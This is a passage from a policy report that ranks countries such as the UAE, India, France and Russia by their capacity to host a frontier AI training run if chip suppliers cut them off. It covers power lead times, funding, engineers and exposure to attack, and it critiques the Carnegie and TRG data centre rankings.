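The indicator to use for electricity is the time from a project's approval to its first running chips. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate 22 months in the UAE, where officials can tell state-owned utilities to prioritize AI sites, 24 months in the United States, and two to three years in most other countries they studied. A country's total generation is a much weaker indicator because the power must also reach the site, and a typical power line between Indian states takes 30 to 36 months to build, not counting delays from land disputes. Price matters less than either. Doubling the cost of electricity would reduce the lifetime value of a 100 MW American site by $441 million, while a one-year delay would reduce it by about $550 million.

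The money criterion covers what a government can spend on its own authority, which national budgets and state fund accounts show. Pledges by foreign companies don't count, because those companies would leave when the suppliers do. Cheap land and labour hardly help. Computing equipment makes up about 80% of a data centre's capital cost, according to a Bank of America finding cited by Phillips-Robins and colleagues, and its price is similar everywhere.

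Contributor lists and the models a country has produced are the best evidence of core engineers. Stanford's chart of notable models in 2025 shows 50 from the United States, 30 from China, five from South Korea and one each from France, Canada, Britain and Hong Kong. Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report*, which dates from when GPT-5 was still at the frontier, found that the top 200 models came from only seven countries. The least advanced of these, Israel, was 11 months behind the United States. Ranking countries by models would put Israel above the UAE and India, which is a reasonable measure of engineers but not of chips. Researchers per head, on which Switzerland and Singapore lead, is misleading because a training run needs a fixed number of people whatever the size of the population.

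### Replacement, sanctions and attack

No public data series measures whether a host could replace failed chips. The nearest evidence combines export rules, estimates of smuggling and forecasts of Huawei's output. Export rules show only whether suppliers consent today, and a government can change them. CNA's *Why is the US targeting Southeast Asia* reports that the US announced new licence requirements on 16 November for advanced chips going to Malaysia and four other countries. A chip factory on the host's territory is also weak evidence unless it can make chips of the right generation, which India's new plant cannot.

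Insurance prices are a rough measure of exposure to attack. Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite an estimate that the price of war cover in the Gulf rose nineteenfold after the fighting began, to $5 million for every $100 million insured. At that rate, insuring the $8 billion of chips at the yardstick site would cost $400 million. But that price reflects the danger from Iran, and insurers have no reason yet to price in an attack by parties to an agreement. The best guide to a state's exposure to sanctions is what it could lose abroad, such as Saudi Arabia's SpaceX shares or Malaysia's electronics exports.

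### What the Carnegie ranking measures

Carnegie's June 2026 paper, by Phillips-Robins and colleagues, ranks ten countries as places to build a data centre, with the UAE first and the United States second. The team modelled a large cloud company building the same 100 MW site of Nvidia GB200 chips in each country. They estimated its construction cost, running costs, taxes, opening date and revenue over twelve years. They discounted later income at about 6% a year and added an estimate of what the business would be worth at the end. The published result is the average of two versions, one in which the site waits for a grid connection and one in which it starts on its own gas generators.

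Speed decides the order largely because the team assumed the same revenue everywhere and chips cost about the same. The differences are small, with the UAE leading the United States by 3.5% of the site's value. If American projects took a year longer, the United States would fall to fifth, and if Indian ones were a year faster, India would rise from fifth to second. The UAE drops to sixth in a scenario where war delays its projects by a year and raises construction and insurance costs. That scenario assumes war insurance costs 1% of capital spending a year, well below the 5% estimate the team quotes elsewhere.

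The model was built to show governments how to attract investment, and three of its assumptions make it unsuitable for finding a haven. It assumes that a large cloud company builds the site, and in most of these countries that company would be foreign. It assumes that the chips are replaced every four years, which requires suppliers to keep selling. It also assumes a site smaller than a frontier run now needs, though filled with GB300s it could still match the 2025 record in about 130 days. The ranking leaves out Saudi Arabia, Qatar, Malaysia, Japan and Russia, and the team has only low to moderate confidence in its timelines outside the United States. The ranking is useful evidence only about what happens if suppliers consent.

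### A ranking that counts planned sites

*The World's Top AI Superpowers in 2025*, a list by the data centre company TRG Datacenters, has a more basic error. It credits the United States with 39.7 million H100-equivalents, the UAE with 23.1 million and Saudi Arabia with 7.2 million. Stanford HAI puts the world total at 17.1 million at the end of 2025, so the American figure is more than twice the world total and the Emirati figure also exceeds it.

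Stanford's number is a little low. It rose by 3.9 million in the third quarter of 2025 but only 0.5 million in the fourth, so some chip designers' latest figures were probably missing. But it also includes chips that were not yet running, because such totals come from Epoch AI's *AI chip sales*, which counts chips when designers sell or deliver them. Neither correction is nearly large enough to explain TRG's numbers.

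TRG took its data from 746 entries in Epoch AI's database of AI clusters, which includes planned sites. Epoch lists the 5 GW campus in Abu Dhabi, planned for 2030, at 20 million H100-equivalents and Stargate UAE's second phase at 2.5 million. These two entries make up nearly all of TRG's total for the UAE, and they overlap because Stargate is part of the campus. This explains how TRG could give the UAE 6.4 GW of capacity, about a third of the country's average electricity use.

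| Country | TRG's total, in H100-equivalents | Planned sites in Epoch's database |
|---|---|---|
| UAE | 23.1 million | 22.5 million |
| Saudi Arabia | 7.2 million | 7.1 million |
| South Korea | 5.1 million | 5.1 million |
| France | 2.4 million | 2.4 million |
| India | 1.2 million | 1.1 million |

South Korea ranks fourth because of one proposed site. The American total appears to include a rumoured Meta campus of 20 million H100-equivalents, which Epoch marked "Unlikely". TRG's chip counts also cast doubt on its compute totals. It lists 188,000 chips for the UAE, and each would have to match more than 120 H100s to reach the country's total, but a GB300 matches only 2.5. China ranks seventh, behind India, mainly because the database contains few of its planned sites.

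Staff at the Federal Reserve avoided this error when they used the same data. They charted existing and planned clusters separately and left China out of the planned chart for lack of information.

### Why the scarcest input decides

Chips without power do nothing, and neither do chips without people who can keep them in step. For each input, divide what a state has by what the run needs. The size of run it can manage is then set by the smallest result:

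feasible share of the run = min(chips, power, money, people), each as a fraction of the amount needed

Averaging chips and power can rank a state too high. Russia has roughly 25,000 H100-equivalents, a tenth of the yardstick site's 250,000, but its data centres have grid connections of 2.6 GW, thirteen times the 200 MW needed. Its average score would be about 6.6, while a state with exactly enough of both would score 1. Yet that state could finish the run in 66 days, while Russia would need 22 months even if nothing failed.

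The rule has exceptions. Under a fixed cap, a state can make up for having fewer chips by running them for longer, as long as they don't fail faster than the work gets done. AI tools may replace some engineers. Most importantly, a rich state can buy chips and hire people while someone is willing to sell and the people are free to come. A cut-off ends most of this buying and hiring, leaving the state with only what it bought beforehand. This is the main reason the candidates change places in the rankings below.

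Exposure to attack and sanctions differs from the other inputs because it affects the chance that a training run is finished. A cluster that Iran or the parties to an agreement would probably destroy is less useful than one would expect from its chip count alone.

### The candidates compared

The table gives the position of each candidate around the end of 2027, if current plans succeed. The chip figures are in H100-equivalents.

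| Candidate | Chips under local control | Who runs the large sites | New power | Money | Core engineers | Replacements after a cut-off | Main exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UAE | Up to 87,500 | American firms | 22 months | Ample | Some, many foreign | None | Iran, US ties |
| Saudi Arabia | About 59,000 | Mixed | No estimate | Ample | Few | None | Iran, US assets |
| Qatar | None known | None at home | No estimate | Ample | Few | None | Iran, gas exports |
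| Malaysia | Little known | Foreign firms | Grid queues | Limited | Few | Smuggling | Exports |
| India | 150,000 | Mixed | 39 months on the grid | Private wealth | Many, untested at scale | None | Trade with US |
| Russia | About 25,000 | Russian firms | Ample, badly placed | Strained | Small proven team | Smuggling | Drones |
| Iran | 2,500 at most | The state | Power cuts | Blockaded | Few | Smuggling | Air strikes |
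| North Korea | Few | The state | Very scarce | Stolen funds | Few | Smuggling | Sanctions |
| France | Up to 115,000 | Mixed | 2 to 3 years | Ample | Proven team | None | EU partners |
| Britain | Few known | Mostly foreign firms | 34 months | Ample | Strong, in a US-owned firm | None | US alliance |
| Canada | About 50,000 | Mixed | 2 to 3 years | Ample | Proven team | None | US trade |
| Japan | Few known | Unclear | No estimate | Ample | Good | Some chip inputs | US alliance |
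| South Korea | No major cluster | None yet | 40 months | Ample | Good | Memory and some processors | US alliance |

The French and Canadian figures are based on how much hardware Mistral and Cohere could buy with their funding, rather than on the hardware they have. Britain and Japan may have more chips than anyone has listed.

The next table ranks the candidates by how soon they could finish the training run in three cases. In the first, supplier states keep selling to the host and let their companies take part. In the second, the suppliers cut the host off, and so does China, as a party to the agreement. In the third, the suppliers cut the host off, but China stays outside the agreement and helps. States share a range, such as 2–4, when there isn't enough evidence to rank them against each other. The ranking reflects only capacity, not whether a government would want the run.

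| Candidate | Suppliers consent | Everyone cuts it off | China helps | What moves it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UAE | 1 | 3 | 1 | Foreign operators |
| India | 2–3 | 1–2 | 2–4 | Chips in local hands |
| Malaysia | 2–3 | 10 | 2–4 | Engineers |
| France | 4–5 | 1–2 | 2–4 | Chips in local hands |
| Saudi Arabia | 4–5 | 4–8 | 5 | Engineers |
| Canada, Japan, Britain | 6–8 | 4–8 | 6–10 | Others rise or fall around them |
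| South Korea | 9 | 4–8 | 6–10 | Time to power |
| Qatar | 10 | 11–13 | 11–13 | No cluster at home |
| Russia | 11 | 9 | 6–10 | Replacement chips |
| Iran, North Korea | 12–13 | 11–13 | 11–13 | No chips |

The UAE ranks first if the suppliers consent, because a full gigawatt is due there around January 2028. After a cut-off, only the chips that G42 may own would clearly be in Emirati hands, and many engineers are foreigners who might leave. If China helped, its engineers could try to restart the seized Stargate servers, and its factories could supply boards, cables and cooling parts.

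Malaysia's rank changes the most. With consent, it has buildings, secured power and cloud companies already on site. After a cut-off, it would have chips that belong to others and nobody known to be able to train on them. If China stayed outside the agreement, Chinese tenants could bring engineers who can, as Moonshot apparently did in Thailand. But American licensing may force Chinese customers out of Malaysia's data centres well before the end of 2027, which would push Malaysia back towards tenth place.

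India and France share first place after a cut-off. In India, Reliance should have the chips, but no Indian team has trained on close to 60,000 of them at once. In France, Mistral has a proven team but may not have finished buying its chips. Carnegie ranks Canada above India because a new site in Canada would earn its investors more, but this report ranks India higher because Reliance's chips are already arriving.

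Russia gains no chips from a universal cut-off, but it rises from eleventh to ninth because states that depended on foreign companies drop below it. Chinese help would raise it further, but slowly, because China would be short of chips itself. The new American rule bars Chinese chip designers from using foreign factories such as TSMC's, according to The Straits Times, and Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to disruptions in semiconductor supply as the United States. Russia, Iran or North Korea could train much sooner by renting Chinese machines over the internet, but China would then be the host.

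The ranking also depends on when suppliers stop shipping chips. If they stopped today, India would probably lead, because Reliance has begun installing GB300s while most of the Stargate chips for Abu Dhabi have yet to arrive. After 2030, Huawei may make enough chips to equip a Russian site, and South Korea could rise towards the top if its factories had learned to make training chips.
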